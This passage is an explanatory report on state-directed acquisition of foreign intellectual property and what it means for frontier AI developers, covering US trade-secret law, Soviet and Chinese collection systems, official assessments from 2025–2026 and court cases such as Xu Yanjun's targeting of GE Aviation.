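# State-directed acquisition of foreign intellectual property and the security of frontier AI technology

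## What is taken, and when a state is behind it

State-directed acquisition of foreign technology means obtaining another country's technical secrets on a government's orders or under a government-run programme. The usual routes are employees who already have access, intrusion into company networks, and schemes that pay experts abroad to bring their knowledge home. Ordinary industrial theft, which is done for private gain without government involvement, uses some of the same routes, and a company that has just lost files often cannot tell which has happened. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability, have reason to care about the answer because much of what makes them valuable is information that can be copied.

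An attempt to take trade secrets may serve a private business or a foreign state, as two American cases show. Donald Olgado, an employee of Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, copied several thousand files onto an external drive. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to replicate one of the company's products for an unauthorised spinoff, and a jury found him guilty on eleven counts of possessing stolen trade secrets, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts in *United States v. Donald Olgado*. In the other case, Xu Yanjun, whom the Justice Department describes as a career officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service, invited an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017. Xu later asked him to bring his work computer to a meeting, according to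 the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. By the end, the FBI was posing as the engineer, and a court sentenced Xu to twenty years in prison.

Both schemes depended on an insider, meaning a person with authorised access. They differ in who wanted the material.

### Trade secrets and patents

The U.S. Code defines a trade secret broadly, as business, scientific, technical or engineering information of any type, tangible or not, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. A firm that lawfully buys a rival's product, takes it apart and learns how to make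 it has therefore not misappropriated a trade secret. According to the US patent office (USPTO), the firm may even own a trade secret in the method it used.

To get a patent, an inventor publishes a description detailed enough for others to make the invention, and in return can stop them from doing so for a limited time. The USPTO's *Trade secrets* notes that a patent, unlike a trade secret, may protect its owner even against someone who makes the same discovery independently. The USPTO's *Trade secret policy* explains that a trade secret has no expiry date but ends as soon as one of the conditions for protection fails. Because anyone can read a patent, thieves look for what a company has decided not to publish.

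The test is also narrower in court than the definition suggests. In 2006 federal agents found about 300,000 pages of aerospace documents at the home of Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer. Prosecutors identified six of these documents as trade secrets and based one espionage count on each, as Judge Graber (2011) recounts in *United States v. Chung*. Much of what leaves a company may be useful to a competitor even if a prosecutor could not prove it was a trade secret. Because the definition requires reasonable measures to protect a secret, an AI developer that guards its methods carelessly weakens its legal claim to them as well as its security. A technique that its researchers have published is no longer a secret.

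### Two offences that differ mainly in who benefits

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes for stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage (section 1831) covers theft that benefits a foreign government, and theft of trade secrets (section 1832) covers theft for anyone else's economic benefit. The comparison below follows the statutory text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and two Ninth Circuit model jury instructions, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* and *Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*.

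| What prosecutors must prove | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner |
| Link to commerce | No such element | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
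| Injury | No such element | The defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure an owner of the secret |
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending, receiving or possessing the secret without authorisation | The same |
| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a fine |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

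On paper, theft of trade secrets has two elements that economic espionage lacks, and it requires the benefit to be economic. These requirements rarely look like much of an obstacle, because an industrial secret nearly always belongs to a product that is on sale or being prepared for sale, and someone who takes it to a competitor can hardly fail to know that this will hurt its owner. The main difference is the foreign-government element of economic espionage, which can decide a case. In August 2026 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out seven espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Chhabria left seven theft convictions standing, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

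"Foreign government" here includes foreign instrumentalities and agents. A foreign instrumentality is any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, so a state-owned aircraft maker or a public university could qualify. A foreign agent is any officer, employee, proxy or representative of the government. Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies. For an attempt, the material need not be a real trade secret as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was. This makes sting operations practical, and the jury in Xu's case convicted him only of attempts and conspiracies. Both sections apply abroad if the offender is American or if someone committed any act in furtherance of the offence in the United States.

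Authorities differ slightly on whether economic espionage requires a government to have asked for the secret. The Ninth Circuit's commentary advises judges to give the espionage instruction when there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". Ding's lawyers made a similar argument from the word "espionage" in the section's title. Chhabria rejected it in June 2025, holding that the text requires only intent or knowledge that a government will benefit, not sponsorship or coordination (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). His reading seems better, since the commentary is guidance and the statute's wording is plain. But under his reading, benefiting oneself through an opportunity that a state provides does not count as benefiting the state.

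A person can be convicted of economic espionage even if no government ordered the theft. Prosecutors may also charge only theft of trade secrets when they suspect a government but lack proof, so a conviction on that charge does not rule out that a government ordered it.

### Four degrees of state involvement

The two offences are too coarse to describe how involved a government was in a theft. A scale with four degrees works better: the government ordered the theft, funded or rewarded it, tolerated it, or had no part in it. Courts do not use this scale, and a case's place on it can change as evidence comes out.

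A government has ordered a theft when its officials ask for particular material or direct the person who takes it. The evidence to look for is lists of wanted items, letters from officials, arrangements for secret meetings, and documents in the thief's possession that match the requests. The Chung case had all of these. During a visit to a Chinese aircraft factory in 1985, Chung received a list of questions about the fatigue life of aircraft and helicopters, and the lead agent testified that documents answering them turned up in Chung's house. In 1987 Gu Weihao, a senior official in China's aviation industry, wrote to Chung with questions about airliners and the space shuttle. Gu offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou and suggested cover stories for it, including an invitation from an art academy to Chung's wife. He also recommended passing information through a mutual acquaintance, Chi Mak,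 as the safer channel.

Even so, the proof had a gap. The charges could only cover conduct from February 2003 onwards, but Gu's letters were from the 1980s and early 1990s, and no direct evidence showed that Chung handed anything over on his trip to China in December 2003. One of the charges was acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which, unlike economic espionage, requires an agreement to operate under a foreign government's direction or control. Graber upheld the conviction because a rational judge could infer that Chung was still following the old instructions. Chung had spent much of 2003 indexing shuttle specifications, tedious work that someone in China presumably wanted done. An appeals court has to find only that the inference was reasonable, which is a lower bar than finding that it was correct.

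In the next degree, funded or rewarded, officials don't name an item to steal but give money or a position to someone who brings technology in. The typical channel is a talent programme, through which a government pays researchers or engineers abroad to bring their expertise to its country. In its case against Ding, the Justice Department alleged that Chinese programmes offer salaries, research funds, lab space and other incentives in exchange for knowledge from abroad. Good evidence would be a contract, grant or payment, ideally one that refers to the technology in question. An application is weaker evidence because it records what the applicant hoped for, not what the government did, and one written after the theft is poor evidence of the motive. Paying for expertise is legal in most circumstances, so investigators have to connect the money to the stolen material. Only some cases in this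 category count as state-directed acquisition. A programme that pays people to obtain specified foreign technology counts, but a prize for a returning engineer does not if the judges didn't know he had his old employer's files.

Toleration means that officials know about a theft and choose not to act. The evidence has to show both knowledge and inaction. For example, the police might receive a victim's complaint and shelve it, or a ministry might refuse a request for legal assistance without giving a reason. Inaction alone proves little, because police forces everywhere neglect commercial crime for reasons such as a shortage of staff. A long run of similar cases would be more persuasive than any one of them.

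The starting assumption should be that no state was involved. Private money and a private buyer support that assumption, as with Olgado's alleged spinoff. Neither the thief's nationality nor a flight home counts against it. A thief who plans to sell to public bodies later is harder to classify. Chhabria saw Ding roughly this way. In a passage that MLex quotes in *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". A state that would only have been a customer had no part in the theft, unless its officials knew where the technology came from.

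### What a frontier AI developer has to lose

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further rounds of training then shape how the model answers questions and carries out tasks, and the finished weights hold the result of all this training.

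Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes and, loosely, the chips that do it. A common rule of thumb for training is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in use and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For every weight and token the computer does about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. With round numbers that describe no particular company, a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens give 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1,900 years; 20,000 of them would need five weeks. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the bill, but it stays enormous. Someone who steals the weights skips it, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

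A trillion model weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The weights are kept in storage at the developer's data centres and in the memory of the chips that run the model for customers, often in buildings that a cloud company owns. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download without having to steal them.

Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to adjust a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says they are found in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to convey one. A company cannot lock up what a departing researcher remembers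 the way it can lock up a file of weights.

Chip and data-centre designs describe the machines used to train AI models. The material in the Ding case included the architecture of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This description comes from the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an announcement that predates the acquittal on the espionage counts. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. These designs sit on internal networks, and parts of them also go to the outside firms that manufacture the hardware.

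Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. Ten trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, fill about forty terabytes, which the developer stores close to its training chips. Much of the raw text comes from the public web and is not secret. How developers filter and mix the data is secret, as are the examples and ratings they pay specialists to write. Contractors may also hold copies of those examples and ratings.

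Model outputs are the answers a model gives. An answer is usually a few kilobytes of text. Developers send answers to customers as part of their business, and customers store them wherever they choose. A rival can collect outputs in bulk through ordinary accounts and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

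## How governments organise the collection of foreign technology

A government that wants foreign technology has to decide what to seek, obtain it, and get it to engineers who can use it. Outsiders can trace all three steps in the Soviet Union's internal papers because a KGB officer gave thousands of them to French intelligence. China now faces most of the accusations of acquiring technology this way. Much of its system operates openly, but few documents show who asked for what.

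### The Soviet system

A Soviet weapons design bureau that wanted a Western component or manual sent a request through its ministry to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian name), which included the heads of the main arms-producing ministries. The VPK ranked requests by how badly one project needed the item and how many other projects could use it, according to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*. It funded the requests it approved and assigned each to one or more collecting agencies. The fullest public description of the system is the US Office of the Secretary of Defense's 1985 white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

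The orders could be very specific. In the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents on several models of the IBM 370 mainframe, operating-system data from 1974 or later, and information on IBM's next projects. The order named IBM as the source and the KGB as the collector. For documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, the VPK approved more than 50,000 rubles, or roughly $140,000. The VPK's total budget for documents and single pieces of hardware was about half a billion rubles a year, a sum the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

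The KGB collected foreign technology through Directorate T, which the Soviet leadership created in 1970, and Line X, its officers in the field. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Most Line X officers had scientific training and posed as science attachés or trade officials. Some worked inside Western companies as "acceptance engineers", supposedly checking goods that the Soviet Union had ordered. They also joined visiting delegations. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House for several presidents, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* an agricultural delegation of 100 people in which about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. He also describes a guest at Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

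The GRU, the military intelligence service, was a rival of the KGB and had about 1,500 officers abroad. It probably filled two to ten times as many orders as the KGB for several arms ministries. The Pentagon attributed this partly to the GRU's bolder style and partly to its officers' better understanding of what the ministries wanted.

In the 1970s Weiss and a few colleagues suspected that a master plan lay behind the delegations, but they had only anecdotes, so intelligence officials turned them away. They got evidence in 1981 through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. Vetrov photographed about 4,000 documents for the French, who code-named him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The documents covered the programme's goals, achievements and unfilled orders, and named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB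 stations.

By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing more than 3,500 orders a year, and according to the Pentagon the agencies filled about a third of them, wholly or in part. They acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents annually. Military researchers used about half the hardware but only a fifth of the documents.

Weiss, who read Vetrov's material, gives a much higher success rate, saying that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The two figures may be compatible, because unfilled orders stayed on the list, and a company that kept the collectors out one year would still be a target the next. If the agencies filled a third of the outstanding orders every year, about 70 per cent of one year's orders would be filled after three years (1 − (2/3)³). This model is crude, since some items are far harder to get than others, and Weiss was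 counting only the KGB's orders.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and that only 10 to 20 per cent of those were subject to commercial, export or other controls, so anyone could have read more than 70 per cent of the total. Soviet collectors went through NASA reports, commercial databases and the proceedings of at least 35 conferences. By the early 1980s their lists also named more than 60 American universities, mostly as sources of applied engineering and only occasionally of basic research.

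The most useful material was harder to get. About three-quarters of the items that Soviet evaluators rated most significant were probably classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted. The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners helped collect about 90 per cent of these items, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of the material overall. The Pentagon considered keeping sensitive reports out of public databases, but conceded that this might also hold back American research.

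The Soviet Union's legal and illegal routes for acquiring foreign technology were parts of one system. The State Committee for Science and Technology spent scarce foreign currency on technology it could buy openly and called on the intelligence services when it could not, as the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) explains. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services also ran a separate smuggling programme, which bought export-controlled machines in quantity and put them straight onto production lines. Over about a decade, the programme obtained more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

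The State Committee was also responsible for passing the results to industry. It processed the incoming material and checked whether the defense ministries were absorbing it. The ministries reported how much research time and money each acquisition had saved, and the VPK compiled their answers into an annual report for the country's leaders. The collectors received copies, so they learned which of their finds had been useful. The reported savings need some discounting, because the Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate them and was itself arguing for tighter export controls.

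Because the Soviet Union wrote down everything it wanted, anyone who obtained the list could see what it lacked. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to the CIA's director, William Casey, that American agencies supply some of the missing items themselves, altered so that they would work at first and fail later. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. He proposed the scheme, so he is not a neutral source on its results. Western governments also used Vetrov's names to expel or expose about 200 officers and sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

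### China's published goals and many collectors

China's leaders set out their technology goals in national plans. The science and technology plan of 2006 called for "indigenous innovation", which officials defined to include absorbing imported technology and improving on it. Made in China 2025, issued in 2015, named ten industries and set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. In 2017 the government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

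Plans like these are lawful, and many countries have them. They name fields of technology, whereas the VPK asked for particular manuals. Still, any provincial official, university president or company manager can tell from them what the leadership will reward. Court cases have revealed more specific requests, such as the questions sent to Dongfan Chung, the former Boeing engineer. These came from the people who wanted the answers, not through a central commission.

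Foreign technology reaches China by routes that range from reading journals to hacking, and most of them can be used legally.

| Route | Lawful form | Where it becomes unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources | Collecting and translating published papers and patents | Obtaining restricted papers by deception |
| Talent programmes | Hiring someone for their skills and general knowledge | The recruit brings an employer's secrets, or lies about the contract to a government funder |
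| Investment | Buying a company, or part of one, with the regulator's approval | The buyer conceals who is behind the purchase |
| Joint ventures | A foreign firm agrees to share technology with a local partner | The partner takes secrets outside the agreement, or officials force the firm to share |
| Spies and network intrusion | None under the target country's law | From the start |

The best-known talent programme is the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Chinese Communist Party's personnel department launched in 2008. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, accepts that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation, but argues that China has exploited it to aid theft. In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee on investigations published a study of several recruits' contracts. Some required recruits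 to give their Chinese employer the rights to their inventions, keep the terms confidential and recruit colleagues.

Those terms conflict with the duties that most researchers owe an employer or a funder, and a recruit who keeps the contract secret can easily end up lying about it. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract for up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with theft, and his case provides no evidence that the Chinese state paid for stolen secrets, though it is good evidence that the state paid generously for foreign expertise.

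After American investigators began scrutinising Thousand Talents, Chinese officials stopped publicising it, but recruitment continued under other names. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering chip specialists housing subsidies and signing bonuses of three to five million yuan, roughly $420,000 to $700,000.

**Technology-transfer bodies.** China also has organisations that find foreign technology and match it with local users. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which dates from 1956, collects and indexes foreign technical literature. Since 2001 the government has designated technology-transfer centres at universities, and local governments run business parks for scientists returning from abroad. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, describes this network using mainly public Chinese-language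 sources. Most of what these bodies do is legal, as most of the Soviet document-gathering was, but they can also pass on material that others have stolen, possibly without knowing where it came from.

**Investment and joint ventures.** A Chinese buyer can sometimes acquire a technology by buying the company that owns it. Governments can block such sales. In 2017 President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, a fund backed by Chinese state money, from buying the American chip designer Lattice.

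Joint ventures are more contentious. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised not to make foreign investors hand over technology as a condition of approval. The US Trade Representative concluded in 2018 that Chinese officials were still forcing transfers through foreign ownership limits and licensing decisions, often without putting the demand in writing. The evidence came largely from companies and trade associations, many of which spoke to American investigators anonymously for fear of retaliation. The Chinese government replied that foreign firms had made these deals voluntarily, and a Chinese law in force since 2020 forbids officials from using administrative means to force technology transfer. Neither "theft" nor "voluntary" fully describes a deal that a company accepts under pressure and makes money from.

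China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) is responsible for spying. It has its headquarters in Beijing and a department or bureau in each province. Xu Yanjun, the officer who targeted GE Aviation, worked for the Jiangsu department. In 2021 American prosecutors charged three officers of the Hainan department with running hackers through a front company, and alleged that staff at Chinese universities had helped to find recruits. The defendants are in China and no court has tried the case.

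The closest Chinese equivalent to the Farewell file is a set of internal documents leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a hacking contractor with customers in the MSS and the police. American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two police officers in March 2025. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into networks on instructions and sometimes did so on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it had stolen. By their count, it dealt with at least 43 separate bureaux and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account. Its targets were mostly governments, journalists and dissidents, so the case offers little direct evidence about the theft of industrial secrets. But it does point to a market in which hackers steal first and look for an official buyer afterwards, an arrangement that does not appear in the VPK's files.

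Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Western officials often cite Article 7 as proof that any Chinese company or engineer can be made to spy. Chinese officials point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

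The text gives little support to either side. Article 7 doesn't order anyone to steal trade secrets or explain how the duty applies to someone living abroad. Article 8 would reassure a reluctant engineer only if an independent court would enforce it against the MSS, and China has no such courts. Informal pressure probably matters more than the statute. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that two people arrested by American authorities for gathering information on the US Navy said they had not been free to refuse the MSS. Defendants have an obvious reason to say this, though it may be true.

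The least documented step is how China passes the results to industry. A few prosecutions have linked an intelligence officer to a university or a state-owned manufacturer. No public record traces stolen files from the MSS to a factory and reports whether anyone there found them useful, as the VPK's annual reviews did. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in the journal *International Security* in 2015 that Chinese organisations probably struggled to absorb much of what hackers brought them. That is consistent with the Soviet figures, which show that four in five documents went unused.

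### Who directs it

Researchers disagree about how far Beijing directs the collection of foreign technology. At one end of the debate, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that the Communist Party's "high command" had combined a campaign of theft with foreign investment to make China an economic superpower (Shedd, 2026). He pointed to the growth of China's economy from $1.3 trillion in 2001 to nearly $21 trillion in 2025. Growth on that scale has many possible causes, including trade, schooling and the foreign investment Shedd mentions, and it is not evidence of who ordered any theft.

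Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi also see a system that the state built on purpose, but their evidence is about institutions, namely who funds the transfer centres, who runs the recruitment schemes and what the plans contain. ITIF describes a whole-of-society approach in which spies, companies and students all cross from legitimate behaviour into theft. That description is compatible with much private initiative. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, objected in 2012 to treating everything Chinese people collect as the work of Chinese intelligence. He thought the services' own operations looked fairly professional and conventional, and that much commercial theft came from people out to make money.

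Part of the dispute is about the word "directed". The plans prove that China's system is centrally directed in the sense that the leadership chooses the goals and pays for progress towards them. That officials also choose the targets and assign the collectors has been proved only for particular operations, such as Xu's. The evidence so far suggests that the MSS and some state-owned industries do assign tasks, but that a larger group of people respond to incentives. A company that loses its designs may be harmed just as much by theft that incentives encouraged, but the incentives don't show that a government ordered any particular theft.

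The Chinese government rejects this description. Its Ministry of Commerce said in September 2026 that the country's advances in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were "the fruits of the dedicated efforts of Chinese researchers and enterprises", as reported in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). A commentary on the Chinese news portal ifeng, *三问美国情报头子* (2026) ("Three questions for the American intelligence chief"), claimed that the US government had never produced any solid evidence.

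That claim is wrong about the courts. Prosecutors showed a jury Xu's messages, and the jury convicted him. The claim is more persuasive against intelligence assessments, because readers usually have to trust evidence they cannot see. The ministry's claim about Chinese researchers may well be true of most Chinese technology, but that would not rule out theft in particular cases.

### Official assessments of 2025 and 2026

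The latest official statements rest on very different kinds of evidence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, relies on testimony that anyone can check. For its 2025 report, it held six public hearings, including one on the results of Made in China 2025, heard from 50 expert witnesses, and published the transcripts (USCC, 2025). Such testimony is useful for studying plans, subsidies and market shares, but less so for establishing what the MSS has ordered.

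In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, primarily in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American AI technology. The Washington Examiner's headline, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), attributes the campaigns to China as a country. Kratsios's wording also covers private companies, so it leaves open whether the Chinese government ordered, rewarded or merely tolerated the campaigns. The detailed evidence behind such accusations comes largely from AI developers' own records of who used their models. These records can identify suspicious accounts but are unlikely to reveal who gave the instructions.

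The ifeng commentary lists and dismisses several more accusations that American agencies made that year. In June the FBI seized 13 domains that it said Chinese intelligence had used to recruit people. In August the Justice Department accused a state-backed hacking group of espionage, and in September several intelligence agencies published a joint report accusing Chinese AI companies of taking trade secrets on a large scale. These accusations vary in strength. Investigators can connect a seized domain to messages and payments. Prosecutors will have to prove a criminal charge at trial if the defendants ever appear, but agencies can publish an intelligence report without having to prove its claims in court.

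Britain's security service, MI5, alleged in September 2026 that a China-linked research institution had funded academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. It said more than 100 researchers might have contributed without knowing it. The Korea Daily, which reported the allegation, didn't name the institution or describe the evidence. If MI5 is right, the researchers did nothing illegal and possibly nothing unusual, since university research is normally meant for publication, but they didn't know that Chinese intelligence would see their findings first.

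The same newspaper reports an unnamed European intelligence agency's estimate that China deploys about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That total includes the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, so it does not show how many people collect foreign technology. The Pentagon's count of 300 Line X officers abroad better indicates how small a damaging collection force can be.

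Some of the caution comes from inside the United States. Magnier (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that when the House committee heard Shedd in June 2026, other witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures. The argument about central direction matters here because treating nationality as a warning sign makes sense if every Chinese engineer is a potential collector under orders. But if most thieves are opportunists, nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, and relying on it may drive away honest staff.

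### France, Russia and the American distinction

Allies of the United States have also spied on its companies. Pierre Marion, who ran French foreign intelligence in the early 1980s, acknowledged that President Mitterrand had expressly ordered the service to steal the secrets of American technology firms. The president who gave Washington the Farewell file was therefore also running his own programme of technology theft. Marion received the order himself, which makes his admission stronger evidence than the news reports that French intelligence hid microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets. Both stories appear in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Cohen adds that in 1996 the CIA gave the Senate a list of governments that were stealing economic secrets, which included France and Israel as well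 as China, Cuba, Iran and Russia.

Russia's 1996 statute on foreign intelligence, which replaced a law of 1992, lists support for the country's economic development and its scientific and technical progress among the purposes of intelligence work. This makes it official policy to collect technology for the benefit of the economy. The statute does not show how much the services have obtained since 1991, and no Russian source comparable to Vetrov has come to light for that period.

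The United States has long claimed to be different. Its policy permits spying on foreign companies for national security but forbids stealing their secrets to help American companies. In a legal study of the rule, Rascoff recounts that the former CIA director Robert Gates said the agency did not penetrate foreign companies to collect business information for American corporations.

President Obama set out the rule in Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014. Agencies may collect foreign trade secrets only when American or allied national security requires it, and not to give American companies a commercial advantage (quoted in Rascoff, 2015). The rule mostly concerns what happens to a secret after an agency has it, so taking the same file from the same company can comply with the directive or break it, depending on who gets to read the file and why.

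The Petrobras affair showed how little outsiders can check. In September 2013 the Brazilian television programme *Fantástico* broadcast documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). One, a training presentation, listed the private network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, among the NSA's targets. President Dilma Rousseff said that if the reports were true, the motive was economic and strategic, since Petrobras threatened no one's security. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, answered that American agencies collected economic information, for instance to get early warning of financial crises, but did not steal trade secrets for American companies or pass any to them.

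The documents showed that the NSA targeted foreign companies. They neither contradicted nor confirmed Clapper's statement, because they showed a target but not what happened to the information. No leaked document showed the NSA giving Petrobras data to an American oil company. Given how much Snowden took, that is some evidence for Clapper's statement, but Brazilians could not fully verify it.

The American rule is now under strain. In May 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told Axios that a leading aim of the agency was to help US companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in fields such as AI and chips (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). An agency can do this without breaking the directive, for example by warning a company about a hacker. At a conference in September 2026, Ellis said that competition with China required different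 intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. Global Times interpreted his view as being that the CIA now counted information held by Chinese AI and chip companies as intelligence (*CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China*, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce accused Ellis of calling Chinese companies "legitimate targets", a phrase from the ministry's own summary of his remarks. The ministry (2026) also quoted Directive 28 and a 2022 executive order that confirmed it, and called the American position a double standard. Ellis had not said that the CIA would give what it found to American firms, so his remarks alone did not breach the rule. But a government that defines economic competition as a national-security threat can use the directive's exception to justify collecting almost any company's secrets.

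Cohen wants to abolish the rule. He argues that the old reasons for it no longer hold because private companies now produce most of the technology that matters for national security, and the United States no longer leads in all of it. He would limit the spying to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only with firms in designated frontier technologies. Peter Chase, a former American diplomat, objected that officials with secrets to give away would be open to corruption, and that choosing which companies received them would be messy. He also asked who would file a patent in a country known for taking commercial technology and giving it to others. *CIA前高官直说了* (2026) ("Former senior CIA official says it outright"), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha, includes his comments and notes that the ban was still in force at the end of October 2026.

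## How technical secrets have left industrial companies

Court records show much more clearly than government plans how a file gets from a company's server to a foreign buyer, because prosecutors have to prove each step. In most of the cases below, an employee who already had access took the material out, though the idea did not always come from a foreign buyer. The fullest record concerns Xu Yanjun, the MSS officer who targeted GE Aviation, because he had his phones with him when Belgian police arrested him.

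### A lecture in Nanjing

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where his job was to procure foreign aviation technology. From 2013 to 2018, he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China, according to *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit's review of his conviction. The MSS officers paid for the engineers' travel and gave them a fee after each talk. Before a visit, experts linked to state-owned aviation companies or to the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics met Xu to discuss the technology he wanted. They then talked to the visitor, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. Few public records show Chinese collectors and engineers working together so closely.

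While MSS officers took some visitors to dinner, Xu and others hacked or copied the computers in the visitors' hotel rooms, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*. Xu also ran an agent in Chicago, a student named Ji Chaoqun. He gave Ji the names of at least nine possible recruits, and Ji supplied background reports on them.

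In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, received an invitation over LinkedIn to give a talk. It came from Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international office of a university in Nanjing. Zheng specialised in composite blades for the fan at the front of a jet engine, which are lighter than metal ones. He accepted because he could also visit his family on the trip. He warned Chen that he could not discuss his work at GE or share its proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he downloaded five export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission.

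In Nanjing, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who used the name "Qu Hui" and posed as a director of the provincial science association. Zheng gave his talk and went home with $3,500 and a standing invitation to return. Up to this point, an engineer who wanted to believe the approach was ordinary academic hospitality could still do so.

The FBI began investigating the trip. When agents interviewed Zheng in November 2017, he agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. GE, which was helping the FBI, let Zheng send a two-page document with a label warning that it was proprietary, which would make it hard for Xu to claim later that he thought it was public. The next month Xu asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work computer and then for the computer itself. Zheng was also to copy the files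 onto a portable drive and bring everything to Europe, where he said GE was sending him on business.

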